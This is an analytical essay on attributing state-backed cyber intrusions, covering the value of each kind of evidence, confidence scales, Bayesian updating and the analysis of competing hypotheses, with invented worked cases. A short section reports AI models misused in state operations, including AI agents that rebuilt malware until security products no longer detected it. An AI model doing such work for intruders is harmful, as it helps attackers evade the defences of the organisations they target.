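# Structured hypothesis testing for attributing AI-enabled cyber operations to states

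## How an intrusion is traced to a state

In computer security, attribution is a judgement about who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. Governments base indictments, sanctions and public accusations on these judgements, though private actors make most attributions. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* (Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues) examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had listed as state-sponsored. Private actors, such as security companies and news organisations, alone had named a culprit in 48 incidents, governments alone in 15, both in 7, and nobody in 12.

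The evidence is usually partial, and analysts often have a suspect in mind before they start. Intelligence services use written, step-by-step procedures called structured analytic techniques to keep such expectations in check. Since 2025, analysts have also had to deal with state-backed intruders who hand much of the work to AI.

### Machines, people and governments

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three questions about an intrusion: which machines carried it, which person launched it, and which party is ultimately responsible. It illustrates them with a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, broke into Karen's computer from a keyboard in Greece. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend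 of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. Two weeks earlier, Ivan had told Sergey over dinner about a problem he was having with something at the San Francisco site, but they did not talk about hacking.

Investigators can begin with the IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet) of the last machine in the chain. The internet provider may be able to match it to a customer named Karen, if it still has its logs and many customers weren't sharing the address. A search of Karen's computer may turn up malware that contacts an address in Greece, which investigators may or may not be able to trace further. If Karen lived in Brazil, they might need Brazilian permission to search her computer.

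None of this proves that George was at the keyboard, since somebody else may have stolen his password. Lin compares this to a car that kills a pedestrian, where the number plate identifies the owner, who may not have been driving. Typing rhythm or a webcam picture can single out an individual, but investigators can name that person only if they find a match in a database. Without a match, they learn at most that the same unknown person carried out two intrusions.

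Suppose investigators do find George, a Chinese citizen working from Greece for a crime group, whose boss has a friend in the FSB. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for holding Greece, China, the crime group or Russia responsible. When a warship fires a missile, by convention its state is responsible unless it can show that the captain went rogue. No settled convention covers a case like George's, so the answer depends partly on policy. Even when everyone agrees on who the operator is, that person may be a government employee, a contractor or a freelancer, as Grindal and colleagues point out, and the forensic traces may look the same in each case.

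An analyst can also trace an intrusion to a government without first identifying the people who carried it out. In 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed a spying campaign that had run since 2006, which it labelled APT1, to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Mandiant had identified machines, many of them on Shanghai address blocks, and online personas, though by Lin's account it was far less sure of the real names. It linked the group to the unit because the group stole from industries that China had declared strategic, and the unit had a similar mission, similar resources and the same location. Mandiant allowed for one alternative, that some other secret and well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had spent years doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". That sounds absurd, but the case for the PLA rests on being more plausible than the alternatives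 considered, so it is weaker if a plausible one was left out.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) expect uncertainty to grow as the analysis moves from technical questions to political ones. Forensic traces can establish how an intruder got in, but analysts have to rely on hypotheses about why.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Most investigations start from an indicator of compromise, a technical trace such as a server address or a file's fingerprint that other defenders can look for on their own networks. Operators reuse **infrastructure**, their servers and domain names, to save money and effort, so a server used in two break-ins links them. What else investigators can learn from the server depends on how the intruder got it. A rented server leaves registration records and logs with the provider, and a machine the intruder owns may reveal a location, but a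 hijacked machine leads to an owner who had no part in the intrusion.

**Malware code** gets reused too. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and a spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not in general circulation. Most code circulates more widely. The security company FireEye has described "digital quartermasters" who supply the same software to several groups. States also reuse each other's tools. Grindal and colleagues note that Russia, North Korea and Iran later used EternalBlue, an attack tool reportedly developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Shared code is therefore decent evidence that two tools came from the same source, but much weaker evidence that the same group used them.

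Tactics, techniques and procedures (**TTPs**) are an intruder's working habits, such as sending junior staff a certain style of bait email and then making remote-desktop connections from their machines to others. Habits are harder to change than server addresses, but security companies publish descriptions of intruders' habits, which a patient rival can imitate. Mistakes are often more revealing than habits. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a request for technical help, which included an email address containing his real name.

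**Language** and **working hours** are vivid evidence, but they probably get more weight than they deserve. Careto, a spying tool that the Russian company Kaspersky described in 2014, contained Spanish slang that Kaspersky thought very uncommon in a non-native speaker. A US indictment of five PLA officers described control servers that were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which fitted the business day in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan rate both sorts of clue as easy to fake. A leaked CIA tool called Marble could reportedly make English source code look Russian or Farsi. An operation with traces planted to implicate someone else is called a false flag, and language and working hours are the easiest traces to plant. Even genuine working hours indicate only a time zone, and Shanghai shares its time zone with Taipei, Manila and Perth.

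The **choice of target** should be harder to fake, since an intruder who steals papers as a decoy must still do the work of stealing them. Theft of card numbers suggests criminals, while theft of military and political papers suggests an intelligence service. The code used in one operation, which came to light in 2014, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". But several governments may want the same papers, and this is also the step where analysts' ideas about who is hostile to whom can most easily influence the analysis.

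**Secret intelligence** can provide evidence that the victim's computers cannot, such as a telephone call between the people who ordered the operation. Rid and Buchanan's example is Moonlight Maze, a long theft of data from the US Defense Department, NASA, universities and others that came to light in 1998. The investigators at the FBI were initially overwhelmed. A Defense Department team then added intercepts, human sources and past overhead photographs of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Those sources made it possible to attribute the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. But an adversary can also deceive secret sources, and the public can rarely check them. *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"*, published by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence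 (ODNI) in 2017, states that the published assessment "does not and cannot include the full supporting information".

### From a cluster of intrusions to a country

Before linking an intrusion to a government, analysts usually group it with others that share its servers, code, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and give the group a name. A threat group is a set of intrusions that analysts think share an operator, which they may or may not tie to a state. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how that security company moves from a cluster to a temporary name and then to a named set. It uses scores to give some evidence more weight than the rest.

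No fixed rule determines how much overlap makes a group. Grindal and colleagues quote a 2010 note in which SANS, a security training institute, proposes judging the chosen indicators by their results. If they go on to catch similar intrusions, the analyst probably chose well. That test is sensible for a defender, but it does not show whether the operator works for a government. Companies also use different methods, so they define groups differently even when they may be tracking the same people.

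DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet domains, treats group names as placeholders that record how an analyst linked the observations without identifying who was behind them. It sees value in grouping activity by behaviour, and in naming a specific organisation when the evidence supports it. Such evidence usually comes from warrants, intercepts or human sources that only governments have. DomainTools distrusts claims that fall between the two, such as "this incident is linked to China". These claims treat a country as one actor with one motive, and analysts make them when they want to name a culprit but don't have enough evidence.

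A group's label can also become less reliable over time. An indictment may establish that a particular state unit carried out certain intrusions. Analysts then add later intrusions to the group because the methods match, which is weaker evidence that the unit was responsible. After a few years, they may treat identifying the group as identifying the country, although the evidence about the country covered only the early intrusions.

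### What "high confidence" means

Published attributions often include a confidence level, on a scale that security companies have borrowed from ODNI. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* describes the scale with minor variations.

- **High confidence**: sound argument and consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and few assumptions. The judgement may still be wrong.
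- **Moderate confidence**: credible and plausible information that lacks the quality or the corroboration for a higher level. Some of it may point another way.
- **Low confidence**: fragmentary, dated or poorly corroborated information, or doubtful sources, so that the conclusion needs numerous assumptions.

American agencies express probabilities in a vocabulary separate from these terms. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) ties that vocabulary to numbers: "unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse how probable something is with how well supported the estimate is. It also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses.

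The distinction has proved hard to keep. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, states that the original 2007 directive never defined the confidence levels and that agencies then applied different criteria. According to the paper, the 2015 revision did not end the confusion. Its example of the nonsense that can result is a judgement, made with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow.

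A reader also has to check which judgement a confidence level applies to. ODNI describes an attribution as a series of judgements about the likely perpetrator, the possible motives and whether a government ordered or led the operation. In the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election, the CIA and the FBI judged with high confidence, and the NSA with moderate confidence, that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances. ODNI also says that a confidence level reflects evidence, reasoning and "precedents", so a state's past behaviour is already part of the grounds for it.

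### Updating a belief

A hypothesis is a candidate answer that evidence can count for or against, such as "State A's intelligence service did this". Its prior is the probability that an analyst gives it before weighing the evidence of the case. One source for a prior is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the same answer held. Diagnostic evidence is evidence whose probability differs between the hypotheses. A bait email is hardly diagnostic, because nearly every intruder sends them. The likelihood ratio measures the difference: how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

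$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

In an invented example, investigators are tracing a break-in at a ministry. State A was behind 20% of past break-ins at similar ministries, so the prior probability that it was behind this one is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The investigators find a malware module that occurs in 60% of A's operations and 10% of everyone else's, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. The intruders also worked during A's office hours. A's operators do this 80% of the time. Other intruders do it 40% of the time, either because they live in the same time zone or because they choose those hours deliberately, so the likelihood ratio is 2.

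$$\frac{1}{4} \times 6 \times 2 = 3$$

The odds are now 3 to 1, or 75%, which is "likely" in ODNI's vocabulary. An analyst who reads both clues the same way but starts from 50% ends at 92%, "very likely", and one who starts from 5% ends at 39%, "unlikely".

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, for any given culprit, the clues are independent of each other, which may well be false. A forger who plants A's malware will probably also keep A's working hours, in which case the hours add little evidence beyond the malware.

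Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. A strong prior may be reasonable, but bias enters when it influences how the analyst reads the evidence. Suppose the analyst who started from 20% decides that the office hours are six times more probable under A, mainly because A is the obvious suspect. The answer then rises from 75% to 90% because the same expectation has been counted twice. Rid and Buchanan imagine a similar case in which the Saudi government discovers that a handful of Saudi Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, and its investigators assume that Iran gave them the task, although the evidence does not establish a link to Iran.

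### Assisted, orchestrated, autonomous

AI-enabled operations differ in how much people do. In an assisted operation, people carry out the intrusion and use an AI model for help with tasks such as writing code or bait emails. In an orchestrated operation, the AI directs the steps and executes many of them through software tools, while people choose the targets and review what it has stolen. An autonomous operation runs from start to finish without human involvement.

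*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, the spread from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The percentages may not hold for all misuse, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. They still suggest that most intruders were using AI as an assistant.

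In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Guru and colleagues call the AI in that campaign an autonomous operator, but people still intervened a little, so the campaign fits better under orchestration. So do most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one of them, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

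The more of the work an AI system does, the less analysts can learn about the person at the keyboard. Whoever gave the instructions may appear only in provider logs, the AI company's records of accounts, prompts and outputs. Lin's last question, on whose behalf that person acted, is as open as before, and analysts still approach it with expectations about rival states.

Experts disagree about whether a formal method can make analysts' answers less biased. Advocates of structured techniques hold that analysts judge better when they compare every piece of evidence with every rival hypothesis in writing. Their preferred method is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Advocates of explicit probability want analysts to write down their priors and likelihood ratios as numbers, so that others can see and dispute them. Defenders of expert judgement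 trust experienced analysts more than any procedure or formula, when those analysts work in institutions that give them good sources and colleagues who will challenge them.

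## The case for structured technique

The main argument for structured technique comes from Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published in 1999. One part of the book covers cognitive biases, and another covers tools that analysts can use against them. The best-known tool is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which has its own chapter.

### Settling for the first good answer

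Heuer writes that most analysts start with the answer they intuitively suspect is right and check whether the available information supports it. If it does, they stop. If it doesn't, they either dismiss the information as misleading or pick another answer and start again. Decision analysts call this satisficing, which means taking the first answer that seems good enough instead of comparing all the possible answers to find the best.

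Satisficing goes wrong because supporting evidence is easy to find. An analyst who suspects state A of a break-in will usually find plenty of it, but most would fit state B or a criminal gang just as well. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is sick but not which illness they have. The analyst can collect twenty such clues and grow more confident with each one without ruling out any suspect.

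Most people can't keep three to seven hypotheses in mind while noting how each item of evidence bears on each of them. Building a case for one favourite is much easier, so they do that instead. This is why Heuer wants a written procedure and doesn't simply tell people to keep an open mind. His argument is better than a general warning about bias because it applies even to analysts who are neither lazy nor prejudiced.

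Heuer also thinks that analysts reject hypotheses too early, because they treat a lack of evidence for a hypothesis as if it were evidence against it. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US agencies had reported "no indication the Indians would test in the near term". But if India was hiding its preparations, the agencies should have expected to see no indications. Heuer argues that with ACH they would have listed "India will test soon and is concealing it" as a hypothesis, and then had to ask whether American intelligence could detect the concealed preparations.

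Heuer chose this example knowing how it ended, so it is weak evidence that ACH would have changed the forecast. But he draws a good question from it. Before writing "there is no evidence that...", analysts should ask whether they could realistically expect to see such evidence if the hypothesis were true.

### The eight steps

ACH turns this advice into a procedure:

1. List the hypotheses. Analysts with different backgrounds brainstorm every possibility before anyone judges how likely it is. Heuer gives no correct number, but suggests grouping them if there are more than seven.
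2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. This includes assumptions, and also things that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but aren't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and work along its row, rating it as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant under each hypothesis.
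4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move evidence that doesn't help to choose between them to a separate list.
5. Work down the columns and draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove each hypothesis instead of proving it.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would happen if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost, and why they lost.
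8. Name future observations that would show that events are taking a different course.

The second step of ACH matters a great deal for attribution. Heuer wants analysts to list their beliefs about another country's intentions and standard procedures as evidence, because such beliefs often drive the final judgement. "State A steals aircraft designs" therefore gets its own row, next to the malware and the server addresses. Analysts still have expectations about rival states, but colleagues can see those expectations and object to them.

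Heuer thinks the third step is the most important and the one analysts are most likely to misunderstand, because it reverses their usual approach. The analyst takes a piece of evidence and asks how well it fits every hypothesis, rather than taking a hypothesis and seeing how much evidence supports it.

Heuer illustrates this by using made-up evidence to assess whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he won't retaliate is worthless as evidence, because he might say so whether or not he plans to. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. Heuer gives an assumption a double minus, which marks a very strong argument against a hypothesis. He calls this assumption a linchpin and has the analyst go back and question it in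 step 6.

The last two steps apply after the analyst has reached a conclusion. Intelligence reports are usually narrative essays, which Heuer considers badly suited to comparing hypotheses. Writers leave out the alternatives because they make the report longer and less persuasive, or because a reader might seize on a rejected one. In Step 8, the analyst writes down what evidence would change the conclusion, which makes that evidence harder to explain away if it appears later.

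The procedure is slow. Heuer accepted that practised analysts could absorb its ideas and save the full eight steps for highly controversial issues. Dhami et al. (2019) found that even analysts trained in ACH skipped some of the steps.

### Counting only what does not fit

Under Heuer's scoring rule, the hypothesis with the fewest items of evidence against it is probably the most likely. Supporting evidence counts for far less, because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. A single item that is clearly inconsistent with a hypothesis may be enough to reject it.

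Later versions replaced the pluses and minuses with numbers. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), on which the analyst adds up only the negative ratings. Suppose an analyst rates five pieces of evidence 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 under one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 under another. The first hypothesis scores −2 and the second −1, so the second ranks higher, although hardly any evidence supports it.

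Ignoring the pluses looks perverse, and Mandel and colleagues object that it discards useful information. The best defence is that confirmation bias operates mainly through the pluses. An analyst who favours state A will notice and record everything that fits A, so ignoring those entries removes the easiest way to inflate the score. The analyst can still cheat by being lenient with the minuses, but only one cell at a time and in writing.

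Some versions also weight the evidence. Stirparo (2017), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, WCry and Lazarus (ACH part 2)*, explains a common scheme in which the analyst rates the credibility and relevance of each item as low (0.707), medium (1) or high (1.414) and multiplies the two. An inconsistent item subtracts 2 points from a hypothesis if it is rated high on both counts, and half a point if it is rated low on both.

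Heuer trusted the arithmetic less than some of the method's users do. He called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and left the decision to the analyst. If the analyst disagrees with the ranking, Heuer advised working out which factor is missing from the matrix and adding it. This is sensible, but a stubborn analyst can keep adding rows until the matrix gives the desired answer. Heuer even suggested replacing the symbol in each cell with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who did this throughout would have the numbers needed for likelihood ratios, which is most of what advocates of explicit probability want.

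### How the technique became official

According to Mandel and colleagues, these techniques were mostly optional for American analysts until two failures changed attitudes toward them. The intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq they wrongly judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction. The second failure matches Heuer's diagnosis more closely, because the agencies had a plausible suspect and much evidence that seemed to fit.

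In May 2004, before Congress reacted, the CIA took every analyst and manager in its Directorate of Intelligence off their normal work for a compulsory half-day on the basics of analysis. *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), a CIA booklet based on those sessions, includes the question "Have you convinced me that you have examined all the alternatives?" in its list of what a policymaker wants from an analyst. An essay published by the website Russia Matters later applied the lesson of Iraq to the hacking of the 2016 US election. The case against Moscow was also intuitively obvious, and the essay argued that the case against Iraq should have left analysts more open to other explanations.

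Later in 2004 Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which has a section on "alternative analysis". Mandel and colleagues write that the act made structured techniques compulsory, but its wording seems looser. Under the provision on analytic integrity, now in the US Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, reviewers are to check whether reports "incorporate, where appropriate, alternative analyses", and an agency could meet that standard without drawing a matrix.

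ODNI's analytic standards, formally Intelligence Community Directive 203, are more demanding. Besides assessing alternative hypotheses, analysts must use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". They should state any assumption the argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and name indicators that would change the judgement. These requirements closely match steps 1, 6 and 8 of ACH, but the directive doesn't name ACH or any other technique. The report of a *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) describes the directive as a list of characteristics that analysis should have, not instructions for producing it.

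The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a training manual publicly released in 2009, presents structured techniques as a way to deal with incomplete information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". In a passage that Mandel and colleagues quote, it calls ACH "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, without citing any evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had produced a companion volume, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer*, in 2008 and built its introductory courses for analysts around the techniques in it.

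In Britain, Lord Butler's official review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons led to similar reforms after 2004. A 2013 Ministry of Defence handbook recommended ACH as a way to consider all the evidence against all the hypotheses "as objectively as possible". By the time Mandel and colleagues ran their experiment on British analysts, ACH was a scheduled part of the analysts' training.

This official backing suggests that agencies believed in the method, but it is weak evidence that the method works, because American agencies had made little effort to find out whether structured techniques were improving their analysis, as the research institute RAND pointed out.

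### How security companies use it

Security companies adopted ACH partly because they face a commercial version of the same problem. A company can get headlines by naming a culprit first, or save work by copying a rival's label without checking it. TrendAI cites hype-driven labels and borrowed names as reasons for having a formal framework.

In that framework, analysts first sort the evidence under the four headings of the Diamond Model, a standard way of describing intrusions: adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. Each type of evidence has a fixed score, which combines a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source with a number from 1 to 6 for how credibly the item connects to the operator. A single IP address gets D4, because intruders routinely rent, share and abandon addresses. A custom-built malware loader gets A2, and consistent targeting of one sector gets B2.

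Next, the analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). They must construct the strongest alternative explanation they can and test it against the evidence. If they can't rule it out, they don't raise their confidence in the original explanation. This is stricter than Heuer's rule, which favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it even when its rivals haven't been ruled out.

The cluster keeps its temporary name, such as SHADOW-EARTH-007, until a review board approves a permanent one. The board looks for lasting signals under several of the four headings and retests alternative explanations.

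The fixed scores stop an analyst from promoting a weak clue because it points at the favourite suspect. But they rate types of evidence, so they don't account for forgery in a particular case. Custom malware starts with a high score whether or not someone has stolen it. Heuer would have analysts ask how easily an adversary could have faked each piece of evidence and who had a reason to. TrendAI leaves those questions to the ACH stage, so detecting a forgery depends a good deal on how seriously its analysts take alternative explanations.

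The framework is also better at showing that several intrusions share an operator than at identifying the operator's government. TrendAI keeps countries and national symbols out of its names. But it uses "Earth" in a name to mean espionage, which it defines as state-directed, and it can give that name to a cluster that is still temporary. TrendAI can therefore label a cluster as state-directed before the board has met.

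### What attribution stands to gain

Advocates of ACH claim that it changes an attribution in four ways. The one most specific to this field is that the analyst has to take the possibility of a false flag seriously. Deception is Heuer's standard example of a hypothesis that analysts reject because they see no sign of it, even though a competent deceiver would leave none. Heuer would keep it on the list until the analysts have disproved it, or at least searched for it systematically and found nothing. *From Chatter to Chain of Custody*, a guide by the security company Qintel, advises analysts to list the known group, a copycat and a false flag "as real options" and score the inconsistencies of each. An analyst who does this can't just count Russian comments in the code as a point for Russia, but also has to consider how an impostor would have written them.

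The second claim is that other people can audit the reasoning. If two analysts disagree about a matrix, they can find the cell where they disagree. An ordinary attribution is harder to audit because it rests on indicators that Virus Bulletin's *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) describes as "a series of intuitions" that ideally point the same way.

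The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017. Researchers noticed that an early version shared a small section of code with the tools of the Lazarus Group, which analysts link to North Korea. Digital Shadows, a security company, thought this was insufficient for attribution, since code can leak or change hands, and published an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) matrix later that month. According to EclecticIQ, another security company, the matrix compared four hypotheses: a sophisticated criminal, an unsophisticated criminal, a state that wanted to cause disruption, and a state that wanted to discredit the NSA, whose leaked attack tool WannaCry used. The seven items of evidence included the shared code, a kill switch, and the use of only three Bitcoin wallets to collect ransoms. In the matrix, the unsophisticated criminal hypothesis fit the evidence best.

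Stirparo then found an addition error in the matrix. The winning hypothesis should have scored −2.121, not −1.414, which kept it in first place but much closer to the hypothesis of a state trying to discredit the NSA. Stirparo also thought hypotheses were missing and added three, including Lazarus. The new leading hypothesis was an unidentified actor who wanted to expose how many machines the NSA had compromised. Lazarus ended up among three "clear losers", partly because WannaCry had a bug that seemed too clumsy for it.

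In December 2017 the US government blamed North Korea. Cybereason's *Breaking the mold* (2017) rejected that conclusion and complained that the government had offered no evidence. If the government was right, Stirparo's matrix had ranked the real culprit near the bottom, and Digital Shadows had judged a criminal more likely than any state. An advocate of ACH can fairly reply that anyone who now thinks these analyses were wrong can see which ratings were responsible, whereas outsiders could not check the government's reasoning at all. That is a real advantage, though I would not recommend a method on that basis alone.

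The third claim is that ACH exposes weak links in an analyst's reasoning. Analysts can't question every assumption, and the matrix helps them choose which ones to question. Heuer reports that people who use it often discover that their judgement rests on very few items, not on the mass of information they thought was influencing them. Those are the items to trace back to the original source. In an attribution, that might mean checking why analysts first connected a threat group to a government, instead of relying on the group's label.

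The fourth is that analysts commit in advance to a list of observations that would change their minds. The list is most useful if they write it before a government makes a public accusation, because governments find accusations awkward to withdraw.

Heuer adds that ACH commonly leaves analysts less confident than they were, because it makes them spend time on hypotheses they would otherwise have ignored. A minister who wants to announce sanctions may not welcome that, but Heuer thinks the lower confidence may simply be accurate. Heuer promises a sound process and better odds of reaching the right answer, but no guarantee, because the result still depends on fallible judgements about incomplete information.

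### An invented breach

In an invented case, intruders break into a defence firm and copy the designs for a new aircraft. The analysts consider three hypotheses: state A did it (H1), another state did it while posing as A (H2), or a non-state actor did it (H3). They rate four pieces of evidence against each hypothesis, from 0 (no inconsistency) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The table leaves out positive ratings because they would not count.

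| Evidence | H1: state A | H2: another state posing as A | H3: non-state actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: code comments in A's language | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| E2: TTPs that match a group with ties to A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| E3: use of a previously unknown software flaw | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| E4: a target that A is thought to want | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−1** | **−5** |

The analysts give E3 the heaviest rating because they think few non-state actors would use an unknown flaw, which is expensive to find or buy, to get aircraft designs. E1 and E2 count only mildly against H3, since a criminal may speak A's language or have picked up the group's methods. E4 counts one point against H2 because another state would more likely have targeted something it wanted itself.

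H3 clearly ranks last, and its ranking does not depend on any single row. Without E3 it would still score −3. The analysts can reasonably concentrate on the two states.

Most of the evidence doesn't help distinguish H1 from H2. E1, E2 and E3 have the same ratings under both, because a state posing as A would write comments in A's language and copy the habits of A's hackers, and it might well have an unknown flaw of its own to exploit. An analyst who started with A as the suspect would probably have counted all three as support for A. They stay in the matrix because they do support A over a criminal gang.

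H1 and H2 therefore differ only in the −1 in the E4 row, which step 6 requires the analysts to examine closely. That rating is fairly weak, because a state that wanted to frame A would have a good reason to choose a target that A was thought to want. If the analysts accept this and change the rating to 0, the two hypotheses tie. E4 is also the item that depends most on what the analysts already believe about A. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of Heuer's book, singles out assumptions about another country's national interest, like the one behind this rating, as especially likely to drive a conclusion.

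The analysts now know what to look for. They could check whether any security company had published the habits in E2 before the breach. If none had, an impostor would have struggled to copy them, and the analysts would give E2 a minus under H2. They could also ask a government for intercepts or find out who paid for the servers. For step 8, they might watch for the stolen designs in A's aircraft, or for the same flaw in an operation that served another state. Under step 7, they would report roughly that a non-state actor is unlikely, that state A fits slightly better than a state imitating it, and that this preference depends on the choice of target.

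The matrix's totals rank the hypotheses, but they can't be converted into probabilities. A score of 0 doesn't mean that A is certainly guilty, and a one-point gap might correspond to a probability of 55% or 95%. The probability depends partly on how often states pose as each other, which no row records. If such impersonation is very rare, H2 is much less likely than its score suggests. The analysts could add a row for it, but Heuer's rule doesn't determine how many points it should get.

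Adding up the ratings, like multiplying likelihood ratios, also assumes that the clues are independent. If the intruders downloaded a leaked toolkit that A's hackers had written, the comments in E1 and some of the habits in E2 both came from it, so H3 has lost two points for one fact.

Finally, the matrix can only rank the hypotheses that the analysts thought of. If the thief were someone like George, whose crime boss had a friend in the FSB, H3 would be right about who broke in and H1 might be right about who the thief was working for. The analysts would have to choose between the two unless they added a fourth column for a hypothesis that combines them.

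## The case for explicit probability

The decision scientists David Mandel, Mandeep Dhami, Christopher Karvetski, Welton Chang and Philip Tetlock study how people make judgements and how to improve them. They accept comparing each piece of evidence with every hypothesis, but object to how ACH uses the resulting ratings. Probability theory already has a rule for combining uncertain evidence, and they argue that ACH departs from it without good reason. Some of their proposals would replace the matrix, while others would correct the judgements analysts reach after using it.

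### What the pluses were worth

In the example from Mandel and colleagues, ACH ranks a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1.

Whether that ranking is wrong depends on what the ratings mean. Suppose that ratings from +2 down to −2 stand for a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying each hypothesis's five chances gives 0.066 for the well-supported hypothesis and 0.026 for its rival, so the evidence is 2.5 times as probable under the hypothesis that ACH rejects. But if a −2 means a chance below 4%, ACH's ranking is right. Its rule works only when a −2 comes close to refuting the hypothesis. Attribution evidence is usually weaker than that, because a state's hackers can borrow tools, hire contractors or make mistakes.

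A commenter on Hypothesis (2024), a website for annotating documents, offers a partial defence. If "inconsistent" means that the evidence is much more expected under other hypotheses, then strong support for one hypothesis should appear as minuses against its rivals, and the analyst in the example filled in the matrix badly. That seems fair, but ACH doesn't tell analysts to read the word that way. Many analysts also ignore the rule that only inconsistent evidence counts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave British analysts an invented problem, and only 5 of the 25 who had trained in ACH relied on inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen also added up the pluses.

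Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that science can refute theories but never prove them. Popper was concerned with universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. "State A broke into this company" is a claim about one event, and almost no single clue could refute it. Jack Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction*, a 1967 article for his CIA colleagues, that evidence seldom settles the matter for one hypothesis and usually just makes it more or less likely.

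The Popper objection is correct but has limited force. Heuer's chapter on *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* cites "the scientific method" as one of the technique's foundations, but his better argument is the psychological one that analysts find supporting evidence too easily. Probability theory also allows for refutation. If a clue is impossible under a hypothesis, its probability is zero, and multiplying by zero eliminates the hypothesis whatever else supports it. But it is a mistake to treat an improbable clue as impossible. The clumsy bug that counted against Lazarus in Stirparo's WannaCry matrix was only improbable, since competent groups sometimes write clumsy code.

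### A word that nobody defined

Analysts using ACH judge whether evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis, but the method doesn't define the word. Mandel and colleagues list several meanings an analyst might give it: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two resemble each other.

Two analysts can give the same evidence opposite ratings if they interpret the rating scale differently. Suppose state A's hackers leave code comments in their own language in 20% of their operations, because they usually remove them, and other intruders leave comments in A's language in 2% of theirs. An analyst who asks how probable the comments are if A did it gets 20% and may enter a minus. A colleague who thinks the comments look like A's work enters a plus. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the comments are good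 evidence for A even though A usually leaves none.

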